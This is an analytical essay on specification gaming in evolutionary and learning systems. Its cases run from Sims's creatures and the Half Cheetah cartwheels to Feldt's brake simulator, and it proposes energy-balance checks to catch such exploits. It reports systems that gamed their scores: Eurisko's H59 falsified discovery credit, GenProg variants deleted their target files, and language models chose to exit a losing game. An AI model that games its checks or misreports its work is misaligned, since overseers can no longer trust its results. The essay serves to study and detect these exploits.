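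Murphy gave playfun no such instruction, and its play in other games makes it unlikely that it had a general aversion to losing. In Super Mario Bros., it finished the second level and immediately jumped into a pit. Murphy attributes this to the measure of progress, which did not include lives and fell only slightly when the player went back one screen. In Bubble Bobble, it wasted its early lives, apparently because dying was a quick way to reach the corner where the dinosaur reappears.

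A later experiment comes much closer to the retold story. *Winning at All Cost* (Malmqvist, 2025) described a hopeless game of tic-tac-toe to three language models and asked what they would do. The opponent threatened to complete two diagonals, and the model could block only one. When the prompt said that the model never even considers a move that would lead to a loss, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini chose to exit the session in 55 and 66 per cent of their answers, and r1 did so in 51 per cent. None of them chose to exit under any of the other five prompt conditions. These were single written answers with no real game behind them. Malmqvist calls leaving the game another form of specification gaming, but the study's headline rates exclude these exits because they count only edits to the game's files.

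## Simulated creatures that moved too fast or jumped too high

Playfun's Tetris score was too low to arouse suspicion. Exploits in physics simulations should be easier to detect from numbers, because they often give a body more speed or height than its muscles could produce, and conservation of energy limits how much of either it can legitimately gain. The best-known examples date from the early 1990s, when the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual animals that swam, walked and jumped.

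### Sims's swimmers, jumpers and walkers

*Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) describes breeding simulated creatures by artificial evolution, with a separate test for each task. Each creature consisted of rigid blocks connected by joints, with a small network that turned sensor readings into forces at the joints. Bodies and networks evolved together. Sims typically used 300 creatures and 50 to 100 generations. For swimming, he turned off gravity, added water resistance and used a creature's speed as its score.

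Some swimmers reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. Lehman, Sims and colleagues trace this to Euler integration, the simulator's method of calculating motion. It worked well for ordinary movements, but its errors built up when a part moved fast, and the twitching swimmers gained energy from those errors.

The jumpers exploited a different bug. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw it into the air. No real animal could jump like this, because the forces between two colliding body parts are equal and opposite, so they cancel out over the whole body. The upward push has to come from the ground.

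Sims's walkers exploited their scoring rule without any bug in the simulated physics. They were scored on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, rather than growing useful legs, because a falling tower turns height into speed. Some added a somersault to travel further. To stop this, Sims first let each creature collapse by running the simulation without friction or muscle forces, and started measuring its speed only after its centre of mass had stopped sinking.

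### How Euler integration creates energy

A simulator advances time in small steps of h seconds. Euler's method takes the velocity v and the acceleration a at the start of a step and treats both as constant until the end:

new position = x + hv

new velocity = v + ha

A weight on a spring is a simple stand-in for a twitching limb. The spring pulls the weight back towards the middle with acceleration a = −ω²x, where ω measures how fast the weight swings. Its energy per kilogram is ½(v² + ω²x²), of which the first part is energy of motion and the second is energy stored in the spring. In reality the total stays the same. Under Euler's method, the total after one step is

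½[(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)²] = (1 + ω²h²) × ½(v² + ω²x²).

Each step therefore multiplies the energy by 1 + ω²h², which is always more than 1.

A single step shows where the extra energy comes from. Suppose that ω is 20 per second, or about three full swings a second, that h is 0.01 seconds, and that the weight is passing through the middle at 1 metre per second. Its energy is 0.5 joules per kilogram, all of it kinetic. During the step the weight travels 1 centimetre and stretches the spring, which stores ½ × 400 × 0.01² = 0.02 joules per kilogram. A real weight would have slowed down and lost that much kinetic energy, but the simulated weight keeps its full speed because the spring was exerting no force when the step began. The total energy rises to 0.52 joules per kilogram, a gain of 4 per cent.

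One second contains 100 such steps, and 1.04¹⁰⁰ is about 50. The gain depends heavily on how fast the weight swings and how long each step is.

| ω (per second) | Step (seconds) | Energy after one second, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 40 | 0.01 | about 2.8 million |
| 20 | 0.005 | 7.3 |

A creature with slow strokes would gain almost no energy from this error, which is why the method seemed adequate at first. These multiples do not apply directly to Sims's swimmers, which were more complicated than a weight on a spring and lost energy to water resistance. But a swimmer only had to twitch fast enough for the error to add more energy than the water removed.

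### Whether the speed or the animation gave the swimmers away

Neither Sims, writing in 1994, nor Lehman and colleagues say whether he first noticed an impossible speed or a strange movement. Sims did warn other researchers that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that leaked energy, even rounding errors, and joked that this was a lazy but often amusing way to debug a simulator. By then he was using a more accurate integration method that adjusts its step size to keep errors small, so he had presumably replaced Euler's method after the swimmers exploited it.

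Sims probably noticed the exploits by watching the animation. He inspected the most successful creatures at the end of each evolution, and he mentions a reel of "bloopers" that shows unexpected methods of cheating. He could not have watched every test, because 300 creatures tested for ten seconds each over 100 generations would fill as much as 83 hours of animation. However, someone who watches only the winners will eventually see a successful exploit.

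Sims also had little basis for judging how fast a swimmer made of blocks should be, so an unusually high score could have meant an unusually good design. A small block quivering while the whole body shot through the water would have looked wrong to anyone. This makes it more likely that he first noticed the problem by watching the creatures than by looking at their scores, but it doesn't settle the question.

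### Krcah's jumping poles

Peter Krcah, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, later bred similar creatures in a different simulator and scored them on how high they jumped. Among the evolved creatures, his experiment is the clearest case of someone noticing an implausible score before finding the exploit, because Lehman and colleagues, who include Krcah, describe the order of events.

In the first version, a creature's score was the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. This mostly produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. Occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still but scored well because its centre of gravity was high from the start.

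Krcah tried to close this loophole by instead measuring the greatest height reached by the block that started the test closest to the ground. A motionless tower would score almost nothing, since its lowest block never leaves the ground.

When Krcah examined the numerical output, he was surprised that some creatures were extremely tall and had improved on the earlier jumps almost tenfold. When he watched them, he saw that they were falling over rather than jumping. Each was a long, thin pole with a few large blocks on top, like a head. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first. As it turned over, the foot, which was the block the program tracked, swung up into the air.

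The new measure rewarded height because the foot of a flipped pole ends up roughly one pole length above the ground. If the pole has length L, the score is about L, however weak the creature's muscles are. An honest jumper with mass m can raise its centre of gravity by at most

height gained = W / (mg),

where W is the work its muscles do during the jump and g is the acceleration due to gravity. To double this height, evolution has to find a body and a movement that deliver twice as much work per kilogram. To double the score of a flipping pole, it only has to make the pole twice as long. If the tenfold gain refers to the honest jumps of about 7 centimetres, a pole a little under 70 centimetres long would have been enough.

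The tenfold gain was suspicious in itself, because Krcah knew what earlier creatures had managed, and the unusual body height suggested where to look. He had also seen tall bodies defeat the previous measure. Lehman and colleagues report that he was surprised but don't say he suspected another cheat, so his motive for watching the creatures is an inference. He could not have learned how they moved from the output alone, since a flip, a simulator bug that threw tall bodies into the air, or perhaps a better jumper could have produced the same numbers.

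Sims had used a slightly different measure for jumping, the greatest height of the creature's lowest part. If the program chose the lowest part again at each moment, a pole that had turned over completely would score little, because its head would be near the ground. It could still score halfway through the fall, while the whole pole was in the air. A safer measure is the rise in the centre of gravity from its starting height. By that measure, a creature that really jumps scores about 7 centimetres, a static tower scores zero, and the pole scores only the height of its initial kick.

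A creature can exploit even this measure by changing its posture. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey describe rebuilding Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000 and scoring creatures by how far their centre of mass travelled. Some creatures started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which moved the centre of mass without real locomotion. A jumper could similarly raise its centre of mass by standing up from a crouch. To prevent this, the measurement would have to begin when the creature leaves the ground.

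### Soft robots that vibrated across the floor

*Virtual, squishy creatures evolve to run using evolutionary algorithms* (2013) describes how Nick Cheney's team, led by Cornell University's Creative Machines Lab, evolved simulated soft-bodied robots with flexible, muscle-like parts. The robots moved with a wide range of gaits and gallops. Lehman and colleagues report an exploit that appeared in this work.

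To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, which were assumed to be more stable. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells. The steps were then so long that the creatures' lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator corrected the error by pushing the cells back up, which added energy that the creatures had not produced. By repeating this cycle, the creatures vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

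The longer step helped because it let cells sink deeper into the ground before the simulator pushed them out. By a rough calculation, a cell moving down at 1 metre per second can sink 1 millimetre in a step of 0.001 seconds and 1 centimetre in a step of 0.01 seconds. If the correcting force acts like a spring, the energy it releases grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step can release up to a hundred times as much. The error resembles the one in Euler's method, where a weight also moved against a spring during a step without slowing down.

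Cheney's team raised the minimum size of a creature, adjusted the time step calculation so that cells sank less deeply, and increased the damping on contact with the ground, which removes energy from a bounce. Lehman and colleagues call the vibration a surprisingly effective way to move, but they do not say whether the team first noticed the speed or saw the creatures shaking. A shrinking cell count would have been another clue, since evolution had no obvious reason to favour such small bodies. As with Krcah's creatures, listing body sizes next to the scores might have been more informative than listing the scores alone.

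### The cartwheeling Half Cheetah

Reinforcement learning can produce similar results on Half Cheetah, a standard test in the widely used physics simulator MuJoCo. A simplified two-legged runner with six motorised joints must run to the right as fast as possible. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) used it to study whether a computer could choose an algorithm's settings better than experts could.

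The algorithm, called PETS, trains neural networks to predict how the body will respond to an action. It then uses them to predict the results of many action sequences and chooses a promising one. PETS has many settings, such as how fast the networks learn and how far ahead it plans, and Zhang and colleagues compared several automatic ways to adjust them. One was population-based training, which trains a group of agents at the same time, regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best, and slightly changes the copies' settings.

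Most of the agents that learned to run scored around 10,000. Some agents instead learned to do one cartwheel after another, and built up far more speed than a runner could. When population-based training tuned the settings for the prediction networks, the five best agents averaged around 50,000. The best automatically tuned agents scored about ten times as much as agents with hand-picked settings.

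The reward is the forward speed, and each attempt lasts 1,000 steps, so dividing a score by 1,000 gives the average speed in metres per second, ignoring any deduction for effort. A score of 10,000 corresponds to about 10 metres per second, and 50,000 to about 50, or 180 kilometres per hour. A real cheetah reaches roughly 30 metres per second. This comparison is only a hint, since the simulated motors need not match an animal's muscles.

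More recent scores from the same task also make 50,000 look unusual. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an automated search that raised a Half Cheetah agent's reward from 3,512 to 7,622 by changing its network, its learning rate and how much it explored. About 69 other experiments failed. The largest single improvement recorded in the search was about 42 per cent, compared with the fivefold difference between running and cartwheeling.

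In some runs the cheetah moved so fast that the simulator failed. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the MuJoCo log message, which warned of an infinite, undefined or huge acceleration and an unstable simulation at 40.42 seconds of simulated time. This failure was noticeable without video because the software reported it and the affected agents stopped training. Zhang and colleagues ended each published curve once a third of the agents had stopped for this reason. An overflow does not always produce a warning, and in a simulation of aircraft brakes it produced perfect scores instead.

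Neither account explains how the researchers discovered the cartwheels, or whether the high rewards, the error messages or the video came first. The error messages could have prompted someone to look at the agents, but they did not reveal the gait, because a simulation can become unstable for many reasons.

The training method affected whether an agent learned to roll. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of population-based training that returned agents to an earlier checkpoint when their performance dropped. When this method adjusted the planning settings, the agents learned to run fast but not to cartwheel. An agent has to stumble and fall before it can turn the fall into a roll, and falling lowers its reward at first. The method removed the agents that fell, so none of them had time to benefit from falling. The training curve of an agent that did learn to roll might therefore have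 dipped before it shot up, although an average over the five best agents could hide the dip.

Whether the cartwheel was a reward exploit is debatable. Zhang and colleagues call it a new gait and say one agent was so successful that it broke the simulator. Elsewhere they write that the algorithm had found a bug that allowed unlimited forward speed. Rolling is a legitimate way to follow an instruction to move right as fast as possible, even if the designers expected running. If the extra speed came from the motors, the cheetah had found a better gait that the simulator could not handle. If some of the speed came from numerical error, the score was false well before the simulator crashed. Comparing the body's energy with the work done by its motors could show which happened, but neither account reports such a comparison.

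### Energy and speed limits

A simulator already calculates every position, speed and force, so it can compare these quantities without drawing a picture. For a body on motionless ground or in still water,

K + U ≤ K₀ + U₀ + W.

K is the energy of motion, and U is stored energy, including the energy a body has because of its height. K₀ and U₀ are their starting values, and W is the work the motors have done since then. For a rotating joint, the program can calculate W by multiplying the motor's turning force by the angle the joint turns in each step and adding up the results. Friction and water resistance can only reduce K + U. If K + U exceeds K₀ + U₀ + W by more than a small rounding error, the simulator has created energy.

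The same rule limits speed. If a 2-kilogram swimmer starts at rest and its motors deliver at most 5 watts in total, they can supply at most 50 joules in a ten-second test. Since ½mv² cannot exceed 50 joules, the swimmer cannot go faster than about 7 metres per second, even without water resistance. A logged speed of 20 metres per second would require 400 joules, so it proves there is an error. But an exploit that raises the swimmer's speed from 2 to 4 metres per second stays below the limit. Tracking the actual work in each step is a stricter test because it can reveal small gains before the speed becomes impossible.

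Some researchers already track energy for other reasons. In *Impact of Energy Efficiency on the Morphology and Behaviour of Evolved Robots*, Rebolledo, Zeeuwe and colleagues (2021) added a battery model to their simulator and included energy use in the score, because a real robot has to be efficient. This was not a check for exploits, and penalizing battery use could even make free energy from a bug more valuable. But a check could use the same kind of tracking to compare the energy robots use with the energy of their motion.

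An energy balance check would probably have exposed Sims's twitching swimmers, his self-striking jumpers and Cheney's vibrating robots, since all of them gained energy from errors in the simulation. It would not have caught the walkers that fell over or Krcah's flipping poles, because they obeyed the laws of physics and scored well on a poorly chosen measure. To detect the flipping, Krcah needed to compare the height of the foot with the rise in the centre of gravity.

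Taylor and Massey used simpler limits. Their commercial physics engine typically advanced in steps of 0.05 seconds, and some creatures evolved movements too violent for it. Errors accumulated until the body parts flew off in random directions. The engine usually issued warnings first, so the program counted each creature's warnings and ended the test when there were too many. It also checked for very high velocities and immediately stopped any creature that had already blown apart. Taylor and Massey expected evolutionary experiments to need such checks with any physics engine.

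The program ran these checks automatically while it tested hundreds of creatures faster than real time. But they were meant to catch a failing simulation, and a creature that gained a little energy with each stroke could have stayed below both limits. Selection might even favour creatures that exploited the simulation by amounts small enough to pass the checks.

Taylor and Massey also point out that shorter steps make a simulation more stable but slower. A researcher can save time by testing all the creatures with long steps and then repeating only the best tests with shorter ones. In the spring example, halving the step reduces the energy after one second from 50 times the starting amount to about 7 times. A sound gait should keep roughly the same average speed when the step is shortened, so a large drop would be a reason to suspect the simulator. A flipping pole would also pass this test,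 because its score does not depend on a numerical error.

Researchers can also limit a body's position or angle. *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2020) notes that Half Cheetah tends to turn upside down as it speeds up, and describes a rule that ends the attempt when the body tilts by more than 90 degrees. That rule would have stopped the cartwheels without anyone watching them. But it would have stopped them even if they were a legitimate way to travel, which an energy balance could have checked.

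A height limit would have helped during the development of NERO, a video game in which players train evolving robots to get around walls. According to Lehman and colleagues, the robots learned to wiggle in a way that exploited a little-known bug in the game's physics and let them walk straight up the walls. Their speed may have been normal, but their recorded position would have exposed the problem, because a robot that can only walk should never be at the top of a vertical wall.

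## An aircraft brake controller that was nearly perfect too soon

In 1997, Robert Feldt, a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, was evolving programs to brake landing aircraft. Evolution seemed to solve the problem almost as soon as it started, because a numerical error was producing excellent scores. In the case of the cartwheeling cheetah, by contrast, MuJoCo logged a warning when the cheetah moved too fast for the software.

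### Stopping an aircraft with a cable

*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes a system that brakes aircraft landing on a runway. The aircraft catches a cable attached to two drums of tape, and brakes on the drums slow the aircraft as the tape unrolls. Every 10 metres, a control program receives the length of cable rolled out and how fast the drum is turning, then sets the brake pressure for the next 10 metres.

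The aircraft have masses between 4,000 and 25,000 kilograms and arrive at 30 to 100 metres per second, with at most 8.81 × 10⁷ joules of kinetic energy. The program has to infer each aircraft's mass from how the drum slows. Braking too gently lets a heavy aircraft run off the end, and braking too hard can injure the pilot of a light one. Feldt judged each landing by four criteria.

| Criterion | Limit |
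|---|---|
| Stopping distance | 335 metres, with a target of 275 |
| Force in the cable or tape | 360 kilonewtons |
| Deceleration of the pilot | 2.8 g |
| Force on the aircraft's hook | Depends on the aircraft's mass and speed |

The 275-metre target comes from a related report, *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions* (Feldt, 1998). All these settings are from the published studies, and the early runs that went wrong may have used different ones.

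### How the programs evolved

Feldt used genetic programming, a form of artificial evolution in which the candidates are computer programs. Each program was a tree of operations such as addition and division. The computer made new programs by swapping branches between high-scoring ones and changing some parts at random. In the published study, each run had 1,000 programs and lasted 200 generations.

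The computer tested each program on 25 simulated landings, or about 5 million landings per run. Watching every landing in one run, at eight seconds each, would take 15 months. The study's 80 runs took five days without human intervention.

The score was a sum of penalties, so zero was perfect. Feldt's *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* describes the penalty for stopping distance. If the aircraft ran past 335 metres, the program received 80 per cent of the maximum penalty, which was typically 1,000 points, plus up to 20 per cent more depending on how fast the aircraft was still moving. A program that almost stopped the aircraft therefore scored better than one that barely slowed it. The other criteria worked in a similar way. Some runs also added small penalties for landings that stayed within the limits but were not ideal. In runs without these,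 a program that met every limit on all 25 landings scored zero, while a single failure added at least about 800 points.

### Why Feldt suspected the simulator

Feldt expected evolution to need many generations because the problem seemed hard. According to Lehman and colleagues, who include Feldt, evolution produced nearly perfect solutions almost immediately, and these solutions braked even heavy bombers very efficiently. Feldt could not find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the physics simulator, where he found the fault.

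Feldt was suspicious because he expected the task to be difficult. Such an expectation is usually weak evidence, but the later results support it. After he repaired the simulator, the best of the 80 published programs still failed 392 of 10,000 test landings, or about one in 25, and the average program failed about 1,299. In his doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), Feldt concludes that the task had proved too hard for the evolutionary algorithm. He did not have these results in 1997, but they show that a nearly perfect score in the first few generations was far better than evolution could achieve without exploiting the simulator's fault.

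Feldt had already described the case in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (2002), before the recollection published two decades after the event. In this version, the programs quickly solved the task with a perfect score, and anyone running the system could tell that something was wrong. Soon every program in the population was using the exploit. Feldt traced a simulation of one of them and easily spotted the fault. He then fixed it, reviewed the simulator again for similar faults and restarted the experiment.

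One would expect such a rapid takeover from the published settings. To choose a parent, the computer picked five programs at random and kept the best. If one program in 1,000 has a perfect score and its offspring inherit the trick intact, selection alone raises its share to 0.5 per cent in one generation, 12 per cent in three and 96 per cent in five. Mutation and branch swapping would slow this by breaking some copies, but the exploit could still spread through the population early in a run of 200 generations.

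Both accounts are consistent with Feldt first suspecting a problem from the numbers, and neither mentions an animation. He also confirmed it from numbers, since a trace lists the aircraft's position, speed and forces at each step. The published simulator advanced in steps of 62.5 milliseconds, so an eight-second landing fills 128 steps, few enough for a person to read through. But only the 2018 version states that early, nearly perfect solutions caused the suspicion. The 2002 version does not make clear whether Feldt reacted to the speed of the success, the perfect score or the sudden uniformity of the population.

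Feldt does not mention the fault when he describes the experiment in his 1998 article, but he warns that the evaluator must be free of errors because it is a "single point of failure". This warning may reflect what had happened. His licentiate thesis, *Using genetic programming to systematically force software diversity* (1998), covers the experiment in more detail and could contain an earlier account of the fault.

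The warning was especially important for this project because Feldt wanted to produce several different control programs and let them vote, so that the others could outvote one that made a mistake. Voting helps only if the programs make different mistakes, and programs evolved in the same faulty simulator could all depend on the same error. Feldt also used the simulator for the final test on 10,000 landings, so a program that exploited it could have passed that test too.

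### How a huge force could become zero

The two accounts disagree about the fault. Lehman and colleagues describe an overflow, which happens when a calculation produces a number too large for the computer to store. A 16-bit whole number can hold only values from 0 to 65,535, and adding 1 to the largest value brings it back to 0. In their account, the programs created an enormous force when the hook caught the cable, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. The landing then appeared to put no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, so the program received a perfect score.

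This explanation is incomplete because zero force cannot stop an aircraft. The simulator must also have recorded a stop, perhaps because another part of the calculation used the enormous force.

Feldt instead wrote in 2002 that the programs returned NaN, short for "not a number", at a particular point in the simulation. Floating-point arithmetic, the usual way computers handle fractions and very large numbers, produces this value when a calculation has no meaningful result, such as 0/0. The simulator mishandled the NaN, and the aircraft stopped "without expending any energy".

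Feldt does not give the code, but the rules for NaN suggest how this could have happened. Any test of whether NaN is greater or less than another number comes out false. Suppose that a simulator contains two rules:

- Keep moving the aircraft while its speed is greater than 0.
- Give a penalty if the force is greater than 360 kilonewtons.

Once the speed and the force are both NaN, neither condition is true. The simulation ends as if the aircraft had stopped, and the program receives no penalty.

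The accounts may describe different stages of the same error. In floating-point arithmetic, a number that is too large normally becomes infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN. The published simulator is written in Java, which turns NaN into 0 when converting it to a whole number. An enormous force could therefore have become infinity, then NaN, then zero, though this is speculation. Where the accounts conflict, the 2002 version deserves more weight because Feldt wrote it only five years after the event. The 2018 version also puts the system on an aircraft carrier, but his own papers describe a runway.

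### Checking a landing with arithmetic

Feldt could have rejected a nearly forceless landing without a picture or a trace. To stop an aircraft, the brakes must absorb its kinetic energy E over the stopping distance d, so the average force is

F = E / d = 8.81 × 10⁷ / 335 ≈ 263,000 newtons

for a landing with the maximum energy. If the aircraft has a mass of 25,000 kilograms, its average deceleration is 263,000 / 25,000 ≈ 10.5 metres per second squared, or 1.07 g. This ignores air resistance and the aircraft's own brakes. The highest force during a landing cannot be lower than the average, so a reported maximum near zero is impossible.

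The same calculation gives a minimum for every aircraft in the test range. Because E = ½mv², the mass cancels out of the average deceleration, which is v² / 2d.

| Mass (kg) | Speed (m/s) | Minimum average force (kN) | Minimum average deceleration (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 30 | 5.4 | 0.14 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 60 | 1.52 |
| 25,000 | 84 | 263 | 1.07 |

The published system already extracted the stopping distance and the maximum deceleration from every landing, so one more line of code could have compared them. That line would catch NaN if it accepted a landing only when the maximum deceleration was at least v² / 2d, but it would miss NaN if it rejected landings below that value, because both comparisons are false for NaN.

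Unlike the energy limit for simulated creatures, which catches energy that appears from nowhere, this check catches energy that disappears. It would miss a fault that hid only a brief spike in the force, since the remaining forces could still exceed the minimum. As with the creatures, tracking the work done in each step would be stricter, because the total has to match the energy the aircraft has lost.

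### Other failures at extreme values

Lehman and colleagues report a related exploit from the same year. Students in Risto Miikkulainen's class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One program, an evolved neural network, won many games by immediately choosing a square extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. At one byte per square, a board 100,000 squares on each side would need 10 gigabytes. The wins would have appeared in a results table, and someone reading a list of moves could have found the trick without watching a game.

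In another case, William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search produced very low energies by placing all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' well-tested model allowed. They patched the model, but evolution found another arrangement that violated a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration. This suggests why Feldt was right to review the whole simulator before restarting, instead of fixing only the fault he had found.

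### Using evolution to look for bugs

Feldt concluded that evolution had in effect tested his simulator, and he decided to use evolution for testing deliberately. His 2002 report describes WISE, a design in which an evolutionary search looks for tests that make a piece of software behave in new ways, and the developer decides whether each behaviour is correct. Feldt kept a person in the process partly because, in the brake experiment, the search had exploited the fault but a human had to work out what it was.

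He built a prototype for the programming language Ruby. In a small case study, it found tests that exposed problems in both the code and its specification. He did not compare it with random testing, so the study does not show how much the evolutionary search contributed. He also warned that a large set of automatically generated tests could give developers a false sense of security if the search had covered only a small part of the possible inputs.

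Feldt acknowledges in his doctoral thesis that other researchers were already using evolution to test software. Nigel Tracey and colleagues, for example, developed a method that starts from a formal description of what a program must do. It searches for a valid input that makes the program break one of these requirements, and inputs score better the closer they come to doing so. Applied to the brake controller, such a search might vary the aircraft's mass and speed and reward any landing that brought the force on the cable closer to 360 kilonewtons. Tracey's team used related techniques on a real safety-critical system and found inputs that triggered errors.

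This kind of work became part of a field called search-based software engineering, and Lehman and colleagues note that later researchers counted Feldt's papers among its important early works. Companies were slower to adopt it. In *An Initial Industrial Evaluation of Interactive Search-Based Testing for Embedded Software*, Marculescu, Feldt and colleagues (2014) argue that the approach could generate and evaluate large numbers of tests with very few resources, but that most companies could not adopt such complex techniques directly. *Transferring Interactive Search-Based Software Testing to Industry* (2018) described the development and deployment of tools for industrial use. Researchers were still often validating their methods on benchmark problems, so it was unclear how well the methods would work in practice.

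## Eurisko and GenProg: top marks from altered or evaded scoring

Feldt found the fault in his brake simulator by tracing one simulated landing. Some systems produce only rules or computer code, with no landing or animal to watch, so a researcher who wants to know how an output earned its score has to read it or monitor what it does when it runs. Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, invented rules for its own use. GenProg, from 2009, repairs faulty software and belongs to search-based software engineering, the field that Feldt's papers helped start. Both sometimes gave top scores to rules or code that had not done the intended work.

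### How Eurisko recorded worth and credit

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived Eurisko in 1976. He wanted a program that could make discoveries in fields such as mathematics, chip design and war games, and improve its own heuristics, or rules of thumb, as it went. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) gives the everyday example that the expressway gets crowded after 8 a.m. A typical Eurisko heuristic was to try generalising any operation that had often succeeded.

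Lenat's companion article from the same year, *EURISKO*, explains how the program stored its knowledge. Each concept was a unit, a record with named slots. Heuristics were units too, so one heuristic could examine, change or create another.

A unit's Worth was a number from 0 to 1,000. It reflected how compact the unit was, how little computing time it had wasted, how many interesting analogies Eurisko had built with it, and how many changes to it had been fruitful. For objects such as weapons, Eurisko kept a second number for the object's own usefulness. In a naval war game, the energy gun started at 500 on both. Its Worth fell to 400 after Eurisko spent time comparing it with other weapons and learned little, and its usefulness score fell to 100 as ships armed with it lost simulated battles.

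When two heuristics were otherwise equal, Eurisko preferred the one with the higher Worth, so a heuristic that gained Worth could get more chances to run.

Each Eurisko unit also had a slot called MyCreator, which held the name of the person who had typed the unit in or the heuristic that had first produced it. Lenat wanted such records so that Eurisko could look for patterns, for instance in everything that one new heuristic had tried. He gives no formula for converting credit into Worth, but his account of a heuristic called H59 implies that discoveries raised the Worth of any heuristic that Eurisko listed as a discoverer.

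### H59 and the list of discoverers

H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, and its Worth quickly rose to 999. For comparison, the article lists Worths of 600 and 650 for two basic concepts. Lenat's team examined H59 excitedly but could not at first see why it was so good. After monitoring it carefully, they eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high worth, H59 "put its own name down as one of the discoverers".

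People often quote this story without its source, which is page 90 of "EURISKO: A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts", in volume 21 of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* (1983), pages 61–98. The journal received the article in August 1982, so Lenat was describing his own experiment at most a few years after it happened.

In Lenat's account, the team examined H59 because they had noticed its high Worth. He describes excitement rather than suspicion, so they apparently hoped they had found a brilliant heuristic. They understood the score only after monitoring what H59 did, so its text alone was not enough to explain it.

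Lenat might have found H59 even if its Worth had been ordinary. While working on the war game, he looked through Eurisko's results every morning, after about 12 hours of machine time. He removed heuristics he thought were invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He does not say whether he was already doing this when H59 appeared.

Eurisko's own records could have exposed the trick. After each heuristic ran, the program recorded the time and memory used and any new units created. If Eurisko listed H59 as a discoverer of 50 conjectures but had recorded no new units from its runs, the mismatch would have been obvious. Eurisko did make a similar comparison for a modified version of another heuristic, H12. The new version passed a quick test of relevance much more often than the original but passed the full test no more often, so Eurisko deleted it.

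Such a check would not have been secure, though. Eurisko's heuristics had full access to its code, so they could have altered any safeguard Lenat added and the records that safeguard used. He found this class of exploit particularly difficult to prevent, and eventually created a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

This fix went against Eurisko's design. Lenat had deliberately avoided separating ordinary heuristics from those that worked on other heuristics, and he had stored the program's control procedure as units so that Eurisko could improve it. But Eurisko's changes to its control code had always caused bugs, so he probably lost little by protecting a small part of the system.

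Eurisko also exploited the rules of a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, to design fleets that won its national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore gave ships that needed 99 people a crew of 101, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough. The game's designers had concluded from a computer model that the best fleet had about 20 huge ships, but Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96. Lenat calls its findings loopholes, although his aim was to win the tournament, not to learn about real warfare. Eurisko won within the rules, whereas H59 had earned its Worth by falsifying a record.

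### How GenProg scored a repair

GenProg starts with a faulty program and a set of tests. It makes variants by copying, deleting and rearranging pieces of the existing code, and breeds the variants with the highest fitness. In their retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain that GenProg relied entirely on tests to judge whether a repair was correct. This made it widely applicable, because most software has tests but very little has a formal specification. According to the project's page, *Evolutionary Program Repair*, GenProg repaired 55 of 105 bugs in one systematic study, at $8 each.

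The fitness calculation appears in a paper that extended the method to assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces. In the experiments of Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010), in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, a faulty program typically came with five tests that it already passed and one that exposed the bug. The score was

fitness = a × (ordinary tests passed) + b × (bug tests passed),

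where b was generally larger than a. If a were 1 and b were 10, the faulty program would score 5 and a full repair 15. A variant that the computer could not turn into a working program scored zero.

Tests cover only part of what a program should do. Le Goues and colleagues point out that it is always possible to write a program that passes an incomplete set of tests but fails the full requirements. The slides for Weimer's 2013 keynote talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, give an example from GenProg's first day. The web server nullhttpd had a security hole in its code for POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a server. None of the five ordinary tests used POST, so GenProg closed the hole by removing POST. After the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

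Removing a feature can be an acceptable repair. Le Goues and colleagues describe a GenProg patch for the programming language PHP that closed a security hole but stopped PHP from replacing single characters. When they replayed old requests to a web server, the patch made no statistically significant difference to the replies. Whether such a repair counts as a reward exploit depends on whether anyone needs the missing feature.

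### Many perfect programs at once

In some GenProg experiments, the correct output for each test was stored in a text file, and a program scored higher the closer its output came to this target. Lehman and colleagues report that after several generations, many programs with perfect scores suddenly appeared. The researchers inspected these programs by hand and found that they were still broken. One program had deleted all the target files when it ran, and with the files missing, the test gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers.

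In Weimer's shorter account of the same exploit, the program deletes a file called trusted-output.txt and outputs nothing. He does not mention a sudden jump or how anyone noticed the problem. Lehman and colleagues cite the 2010 paper on assembly code for this case, but that paper does not mention the deletion. The evidence for the jump is therefore a recollection published years later, though it comes from people who worked on the experiments.

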